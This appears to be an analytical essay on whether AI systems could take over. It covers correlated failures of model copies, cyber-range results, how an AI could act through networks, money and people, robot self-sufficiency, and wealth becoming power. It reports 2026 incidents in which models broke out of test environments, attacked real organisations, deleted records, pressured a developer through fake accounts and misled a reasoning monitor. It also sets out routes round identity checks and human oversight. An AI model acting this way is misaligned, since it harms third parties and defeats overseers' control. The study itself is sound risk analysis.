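Copies of an AI can do great damage at once without agreeing to. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 copies fail every day, and people get used to catching them. If the failures are perfectly correlated, every copy fails together on about one day in a thousand, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but in the correlated case there is a 69% chance that the first year passes without a failure, so a good safety record is much less reassuring when every user depends on the same model.

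Real copies would fall somewhere between these cases. They share the same weights but have different contexts, so a mass failure would probably need something that reached many contexts at once, such as a major news event or a faulty update. Having one AI review another's work is also less reliable when they share weights, because the reviewer may miss the same errors.

Even so, a million copies making the same mistake would not be coordinated. They might all stop processing payments, which would be a disaster, but to hold out against a human response, different copies would have to do different things in a sensible order. The similarity between copies would also help the people responding. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in one copy has probably found it in all of them, and the developer can correct or withdraw every copy it hosts.

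### Rival owners and competing models

Karnofsky argues against the idea that rival AIs would keep each other in check, but his argument requires AIs from different companies to cooperate, which is harder than cooperation between copies of one model. Models from different developers do not share weights, and their users give them conflicting jobs. In an economy like the one Drexler describes, most of those jobs would also be narrow and temporary. Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs would form a united faction at all.

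Chip ownership is also fairly dispersed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading developers are growing faster than the whole industry, so this protection may weaken.

Having many owners also matters less if they all rent the same model. If two competing banks both used Claude, their copies would have identical weights even though the banks wanted opposite things. The banks' instructions and separate networks would keep the copies apart, but any dangerous aim in the weights would be present in both.

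A coalition against people therefore looks most plausible inside a single AI company. Copies working on its research may already share weights, files, message channels and assigned roles, because the company needs them to work as a team. They would still need a common aim that conflicts with the company's, and enough trust in one another that none would report the rest.

People who *wanted* the copies to act together could arrange it much more easily. A company's leaders, or a government that had taken over its data centres, could give every copy the same orders, issue credentials so that copies could recognise each other, and replace any copy that refused.

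## Whether an AI can act on the world through existing networks and people

A language model produces text, which affects the world outside the data centre only if software runs it as a command or a person reads it and acts on it. This also applies to a million copies with a common plan. An AI without its own robots would have to work through existing networks, machines and people, most of which are already under someone else's authority.

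### From text to physical effect

| Link | What an AI needs | Where people can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software that turns its output into clicks, messages or commands | The operator limits, records or withdraws access |
| Accounts and money | An identity that other services accept, and funds | Identity checks, spending limits, frozen accounts |
| Machines | Access to the controls, and knowledge of the equipment | Separate networks, mechanical safety devices, manual operation |
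| People | Pay, a good argument or a believable lie | Second signatures, a call to check, a report to the police |

The first link is the easiest to cut, because whoever runs the model chooses its tools. It is also the one customers most want to keep, since an agent that can't send email or buy anything is of little use.

An AI may have trouble getting money. It can't open a bank account in its own name, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It would have to borrow or steal the use of someone else's account, or open one under a false identity. It could use cryptocurrency without a bank, but most landlords and suppliers want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert between the two usually check identities, as banks do.

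Software already controls pumps, circuit breakers and cranes, so an AI that gained access to the right network could operate heavy equipment without building any. But it would be limited to what those machines can do. Someone who takes over a water pump can stop the water, which might be a disaster, but can't use the pump to make computer chips.

People are the most adaptable means an AI has of acting on the world. One person can sign a lease, collect a parcel and plug in a server, and may not know that the instructions came from an AI. But people also talk to each other, get suspicious and fail to turn up.

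### Breaking into a hardened network

An AI that can break into computers needs less permission from their owners, so its hacking skill is a rough measure of its reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this skill with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version was also the first model to beat a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

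AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs would not be surprising even if the true success rate were about 80%, which would still be very high. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs.

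The conditions favoured the attacker, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. One standard Windows protection was off, and the models only had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems.

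Other differences from a real company could have made Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It had no cloud services, which most organisations use and which bring defences of their own. It also had no real users to fool and no forgotten old machines, which often help intruders. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could have improved the results.

The missing security team probably matters most, because 15 hours is a long time to notice an intruder. But having a team doesn't guarantee a response. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into two real organisations. A water utility quickly isolated the intrusion, while a government body failed to act on its alerts. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected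 Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the testers still gained deep control of both networks. An AI's chance of success therefore depends a good deal on which organisation it has to break into.

Tests on real products suggest that AI models' hacking ability was still limited. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

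OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, develop working attacks of every severity on many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. The rating concerns breaking into systems, but an intruder may still be unable to keep its access or cause physical effects.

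AI models can get from an office network to machinery, at least in a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the network's edge, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, and they also moved physical equipment. However, the laboratory was isolated, and a working plant also has operators who can see when a valve is wrongly open.

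### The real intrusions of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the models then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), hundreds of agents took part.

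The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. It had been told there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, and Claude attacked real organisations.

| Model | What it reached | What happened next |
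|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | It kept going after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed its malicious software package, and through one of them a security company's database | The public library that hosted the package removed it after about an hour |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped when it realised the target was real |
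| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | It had broken in after failing to abort its task |

The models in the first three incidents used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. This weakens the case that organisations would spot an AI intruder, although a model trying to take over a company's whole network would probably be easier to detect than one looking for a single secret.

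The intrusions gave the Claude models data, passwords and the ability to run code on other people's machines. Opus 4.7 also deleted some records. But none of the Claude models gained control of industrial equipment or money, and none tried to copy itself out of its test environment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. OpenAI's models were also far from being able to run a power station, but they got further in one respect, because an intruder at Hugging Face might be able to reach some of the many organisations it supplies with software and data.

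Mythos 5's attempt to publish its package shows how the links in the table depend on each other. The model needed an account with the software library, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number but failed to get any money. The check on money worked, but the model got around it by finding a free email service that the library hadn't blocked.

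In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test environments. By September, it also blamed reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behaviour. However, another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the targets were simulated. A model can therefore mislead another AI that checks its use of tools.

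### People who are paid, persuaded or deceived

One of the clearest cases of a model trying to work through a person comes from a test by AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone outside the exercise. The test shows that a model can think of using people, but it doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed.

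Controlled experiments provide success rates for AI persuasion, mostly for changing opinions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models argued for political positions in conversations with about 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation moved people's views by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

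Views on familiar questions are harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2025, in which a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points.

Two other studies compared AI with human persuaders. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time and human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for succeeding,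 about 60%.

However, an AI that relies on people to act for it has to do more than persuade them to agree with it. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points, but they found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. So the many studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to how well an AI could recruit people. Signing a petition is also much easier and less risky than letting a stranger into a control room, for which a technician could go to prison.

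Averages may also be the wrong measure for recruitment. An election campaign has to move many people a little, but an AI looking for a proxy might need only one person willing to do a great deal. If one person in 10,000 would run an odd errand for a stranger online, an AI that wrote to a million people could expect 100 recruits, but any of the other 999,900 might report it. Mass recruitment therefore works better for errands that look innocent than for ones that seem suspicious.

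People need much less persuasion to run innocent-looking errands for pay. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with help from a human tester, got an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Ordinary delivery firms and tradespeople will also take jobs from anyone who can email and pay.

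Managing a business is harder for an AI than placing an order, partly because people can talk it into bad decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People stocked the shelves while Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Newer models with better tools did much better later that year, but *Wall Street Journal* staff testing a similar agent persuaded it to give away its stock.

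In 2026, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna the job of running it. Luna hired people to work there, but Andon Labs remained their legal employer and could have taken back the shop, the bank account and the agent's access at any time. The trial is good evidence that people will take instructions from an AI when a company backs it. A takeover would need people who kept working for the AI after the company told them to stop, and the trial doesn't show how many would.

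### The missing practical steps

One critic objected in 2022 that well-known takeover scenarios skip the practical work between having a plan and carrying it out. New weapons need specialised factories, materials, skilled workers and repeated testing, which intelligence alone can't supply. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production. An AI that invented a new technology would still have to build a prototype, find out why it didn't work and try again, all without anyone questioning its purpose.

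The critic also doubted that AI could command people's loyalty. Leaders such as Napoleon relied on personal presence and a record of success as well as cleverness. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him, and one that relied on bribes could not keep paying them once a government froze its money. On this view, many scenarios simply define the AI as having the social skills their plots require.

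Parts of this objection are weaker now. Models became quite persuasive without developers training them specifically for it, and AI breaking into companies is no longer hypothetical. The points about building and testing have held up better, because the 2026 intrusions did not speed up manufacturing. Those points matter less if the AI can use existing equipment, including weapons, but proponents would then need to explain how it would get control of that equipment.

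Defenders of the scenarios reply that nobody needs to know which practical steps an AI would take, because an attacker needs only one route that people failed to close. This argument holds when attempts are cheap, failures have no consequences and any target will do. If one organisation in a thousand has a weakness that a model can exploit, a model that tries 9,000 organisations has a 99.99% chance of finding at least one such weakness. The internal research model at Anthropic worked in much this way, and software that costs $168 a run makes the approach affordable.

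The reply is much weaker when the AI needs a particular target. With the same odds, its chance of getting into the one power company that matters is 0.1%, and getting into a dental practice elsewhere doesn't help. Getting in somewhere is also not enough to defeat organised opposition, which would require many successes in places that people guard more carefully.

Failures can also alert the defenders. If an AI has ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 89%. But if it has to try them one at a time, and each failure has a 50% chance of getting it shut down, its overall chance falls to about 33%. Defenders don't have to close all ten routes in advance if they can notice and respond to the second or third attempt. Routes that share a link can also fail together. For example, if the AI lost the computers it runs on,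 it would lose every way of getting money.

Finally, an AI loses the attacker's advantage once it has assets to defend. An intruder who wants a secret can take it and leave, but an AI that wants lasting power has to keep its servers running, its accounts open and its proxies loyal for months or years. It has to guard every link in its supply chain, while people need to find only one they can cut. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs hide while they build up their strength, and they face this problem for as long as they hide. An AI that could win within days would avoid most of this problem, but winning that quickly takes far greater abilities than breaking into a company.

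### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the claim for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the overall conclusion was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or on training meant to give the models good aims.

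The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

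If the July models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough, we can't assume that more capable models will be safe too. The December result on Zero Energy shows how quickly a limit on capability can disappear. OpenAI's next generation of models succeeded in every attempt on that network, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This result doesn't overturn METR's judgement, because it concerns another company's models and only one kind of ability.

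## Whether AI could keep the physical economy running without people

An AI in a data centre depends on the people who run the power station, mend the cooling pumps and make replacement chips. As long as those people can stop work, they can bargain with the AI or cut off what it needs to run, so any advantage it has over them may not last.

Using that leverage would hurt people too. If AI already did most paid work, cutting power to its data centres might stop payrolls, hospitals and food deliveries. The outcome would then depend partly on which side could hold out longer.

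### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. The power grid has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones. Much of the skill is in their engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

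An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but without practice its future would depend on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn the jobs. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising with a private chip factory or power grid much more easily than they would notice its hidden aims. This is true of a secret factory, but companies are openly trying to automate such work, so an AI could get much of its practice in projects its owners pay for.

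The AI could also keep people working for it until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks it would be hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of skilled people all over the world, not just a few it had picked. But most of them would only have to keep doing their usual jobs for their usual pay, and many might not know who was in charge.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to gather power and kill people.

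One reader complained that the argument was made without trying to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so leaves out partial solutions. For example, if an AI ran a tenth of the world's chips at a time and replaced them with spares every six years, the supply would last 60 years, as long as the spares didn't deteriorate in storage. Electricity is a much more urgent problem than chip lifetime.

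*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that a superintelligence could use existing robots and laboratories to build better ones until it was self-sufficient. It might start with one data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots. But those robots would need spare parts, and nobody would be making them if everyone had just died. A commenter on *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* guesses that building the infrastructure might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. The commenter also thinks the infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

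### What one data centre needs

Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. It would also have to put up buildings and power stations, and repair everything.

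| What a data centre needs | How soon a stoppage would matter | What robots and software can do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Software can adjust pumps and fans, but people repair them |
| Electricity | Hours or days, depending on backup fuel | A humanoid robot has demonstrated an inspection task |
| Server maintenance | Weeks or months | Robots on trial swap cables and restart servers |
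| Spare parts | Months | Robot arms do repetitive factory work alongside people |
| New chips | Years | Machines do much of the routine work, but people fix and adjust them |
| Lithography machines | Years, as the existing ones wear out | Specialists build and service them |

The server robots are Meta's (Abdullahi 2026, *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*). One worker feared that they could replace 80% of the work (TechRadar, *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*). The inspection took place at a robotics conference in Beijing (Tao and Zhang 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*), and a conference demonstration falls far short of showing that robots could keep a power station running through a winter.

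Robots are already common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, including more than 600,000 installed in 2025. The average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a task in a fixed place, so they can't go to a broken pump and diagnose the fault.

Humanoid robots might eventually keep the physical economy running without people. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, at an average price of just under $30,000, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. About 69% went to places such as laboratories, classrooms and exhibitions. Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according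 to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a higher figure from the head of a Chinese industry body, who also said manufacturers were putting robots to work on trial factory lines.

Even 40,000 is tiny compared with the workforce that keeps AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

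Robot counts are also poor evidence of whether robots could manage alone. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that combine harvesters multiply what farmers produce, but would produce nothing if nobody could do any farm work. She says the same is true of machines in every major sector, and calls the point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves *adequacy*.

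### The last 1% of the work

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. Robot hands lack the fine touch that people use to pick something up without crushing it, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth having. He also expects firms to keep buying simpler machines that do 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. That person has to be on site, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole, so the last 1% of the work could require an enormous number of people.

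Skills that nobody has written down are another obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because chip production is so profitable, and that a more general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her argument works well for chip factories but less well for the thousands of dull components they depend on, because making any one of them may not be profitable enough to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots arriving.

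### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation if anyone survived to rebuild.

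They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered diseases.** They could not rule these out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had cut themselves off.
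- **Heating the planet.** Ordinary climate change would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. They considered this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure how AI would contribute to it.

The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last is a serious obstacle in the disease scenario. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The AI would therefore lose its power supply before it had hunted down the survivors.

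The greenhouse gases are different because they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Once enough had been released, the heating would continue even if the AI shut down. An AI that didn't need to survive therefore wouldn't have to be self-sufficient in this case.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

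That is a good reason not to treat RAND's bar as the bar for a takeover. Defeating organised opposition is much easier than finding every survivor. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and a whole nation supplied that army with weapons, food and replacement workers. An AI would need some substitute for that nation, or would have to rely on the people it had defeated.

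### Robots that build robots

An AI could end its dependence on people faster if robots built more robots. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, examine this possibility for Forethought. An *industrial explosion* is rapid, accelerating growth in physical production, driven by AI and robots. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases:

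1. AI directs human workers, for instance by telling each one what to do next.
2. Robots and automated factories build more robots and factories.
3. Machines make products with atomic precision.

The first phase could raise output a great deal while leaving AI as dependent on people as before. Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of the gain draws on how much workers differ in productivity. David Manheim argued that they had underestimated the gain by assuming that productivity is normally distributed, because the best workers may be many times better than average. But if some of the best workers owe their results to manual skill gained through practice, instructions through an earpiece won't bring everyone else up to their level.

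The physical economy depends less on people in the second phase. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason might be that building a second copy of a working factory can double output without any new ideas, whereas progress in software research depends on continually finding improvements.

### A doubling-time calculation

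Suppose a robot needs T months of work to build another robot, including its share of the new mines, factories and power stations, and lasts D months before it wears out. If robots do nothing but build more robots, their numbers double every

0.693 / (1/T − 1/D) months.

A humanoid robot costs about $30,000 today. If it did $30,000 worth of useful work a year, it would earn the price of another in 12 months. The doubling time, T, is probably longer than that, because today's price doesn't cover the cost of building new mines and power stations. The table shows how long it would take to go from a million robots to a billion, which is about ten doublings.

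| Assumptions | Doubling time | From a million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months of work per robot, five-year life | 10 months | 9 years |
| The same, with an 18-month life | 25 months | 21 years |
| Five-year life, but each new robot arrives six months after the work on it | 15 months | 12 years |
| Weekly doubling | 1 week | 10 weeks |

Lee's point about repairs matters because if robots lasted only 12 months, they would wear out as fast as they could replace themselves, and their numbers would never grow.

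Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling. If nothing wore out or was delayed, each robot would have to build another, plus its share of everything else, in about ten days. Nothing in the present economy reproduces itself nearly that fast, but many living things multiply faster. Hadshar and Davidson use biology as a guide to the upper limit on speed. One reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, since machines can move faster than cheetahs. It may well not have, but fast-breeding organisms are small and grow from materials around them, without needing chip factories, so they are better evidence about microscopic machines than about humanoid robots. Cotra also considers microscopic machines a possible route to self-sufficiency.

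### What would slow it down

If a billion robots each used 500 watts on average, they would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's current electricity output. Robots would have to build much of the generating capacity to supply this, as well as the capacity to power mines, factories and data centres.

*Materials and parts.* *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) identifies the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb, as the component that would run out first. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers, and current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number needed. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

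A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. War has sped up production before, but the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War, even with massive government funding.

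Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They mostly leave out robots building robots, and they assume that people run the expansion, so superintelligent management could make it faster.

Factories, mines and power lines need land and official approval. Lee points to Waymo's driverless taxis, which work well but still need years of factory building and regulatory approval to spread. An AI that was still hiding its aims would have to wait for regulators, though one that had already seized a government could ignore them.

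### On the first day or eventually

To survive, an AI that killed everyone at once would need to be self-sufficient on the first day, while one that took control and kept people at work would need self-sufficiency only by the time it lost their cooperation. Cotra thinks AI could hold robust control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Lee can imagine people with cameras and earpieces doing whatever an AI told them, at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he doubts they would put up with it.

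Much would depend on how many people the AI still needed. If one person in 10,000 would willingly work for it, it would have about 800,000 volunteers worldwide. That is far too few to replace tens of millions of workers spread across every mine and power grid, and many would have the wrong skills. If robots had done enough of the work that the AI needed only a few thousand people, it might find enough volunteers, or coerce others to make up the shortfall, and a general strike would no longer threaten it.

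Until then, people would keep some leverage. They might have years to strike, sabotage equipment or rebuild an opposition if the doubling time were 15 months, but they would have almost no time to organise if it were one week.

An AI could avoid this period by waiting. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper. People probably wouldn't notice when machines first became able to do all of this work without them, since testing that would mean stopping all human work. If an AI hid its aims until then, it would have a supply chain that people had built but that no longer needed them.

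## Whether control of wealth becomes political and military power

A supply chain that ran without human workers would still have human owners. Companies would own the robots, mines and chip factories, and a state would enforce their property rights. Arguments about AI takeover often omit this, as Carlsmith does when he treats money as obviously helpful to an AI.

It is possible to produce wealth without owning it, and to own wealth without commanding any force. A payroll program, for example, owns none of the wealth it produces, and a retired dentist with a share portfolio commands nobody. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI is, under present law, the property of the company that made it. AI could therefore do all the paid work in a country and own nothing.

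### Owners and armies

A government that controls the police can seize a private fortune. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia, controlled the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. That October, armed agents arrested him on his private jet. The tax authorities then demanded about $27 billion from Yukos. The state auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing business to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's main shareholders $50 billion, but Russia has not paid.

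The English East India Company shows how wealth can become military power. It started in 1600 as a trading business with a royal charter, and hired soldiers to guard its warehouses. After it won battles in Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there in 1765. The taxes paid for more soldiers, and by the early 1800s the company had an army of about 200,000. But it expanded while the Mughal state was falling apart, and it had British backing. Britain took over its territory in 1858, after much of the company's Indian army mutinied.

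An AI company's position today is more like that of Yukos. Its data centres are at known addresses in countries with working courts and armies. To turn its wealth into military power, the company would need a weak or friendly state, or weapons the state could not match.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could lose power even if no AI tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens because citizens vote, strike and protest, and because governments depend on them for taxes, soldiers and the daily work of running the state. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has seen a state without it.

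AI could gradually end governments' dependence on their citizens. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. AI systems would do the work of police and civil servants, leaving fewer officials who might refuse an order, and better surveillance would let a government break up protests before they grew. Each government would feel pressure to automate, because a rival that automated faster would become stronger. Companies that gained from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on keeping the rules favourable.

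Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the mild one, people are richer than ever but no longer influence what the economy produces or what the state does. In the harsh one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe the same incentives but put more emphasis on who gains power. They argue that it would go to the companies that own the AI and to the states that tax them, because neither would earn anything from educating or employing ordinary people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

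The incentive is real, but it may be weaker than these arguments imply. Retired people mostly don't work or fight, yet Social Security and Medicare, which go mainly to them, take about a third of US federal spending. They vote, and the state carries out the results of elections. Economic growth would also make supporting people more affordable. If output rose tenfold, giving everyone today's average income would take a tenth of it. Drago and Laine reply that a country that paid for this might fall behind one that didn't. That would be a serious problem in an arms race between equals, but a country with a comfortable lead could afford the expense.

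Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios feedback always makes matters worse and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they think is happening, as depositors do when a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank. The expectation of powerful AI might therefore set off mass movements, bans or conflict before the technology arrives. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

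Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce each other, which explains why resistance would be hard but not why it would fail. Timing probably matters more, because strikes lose their force once machines can do the work. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the early years. Even so, the public would not necessarily win a conflict.

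### The evidence from oil states

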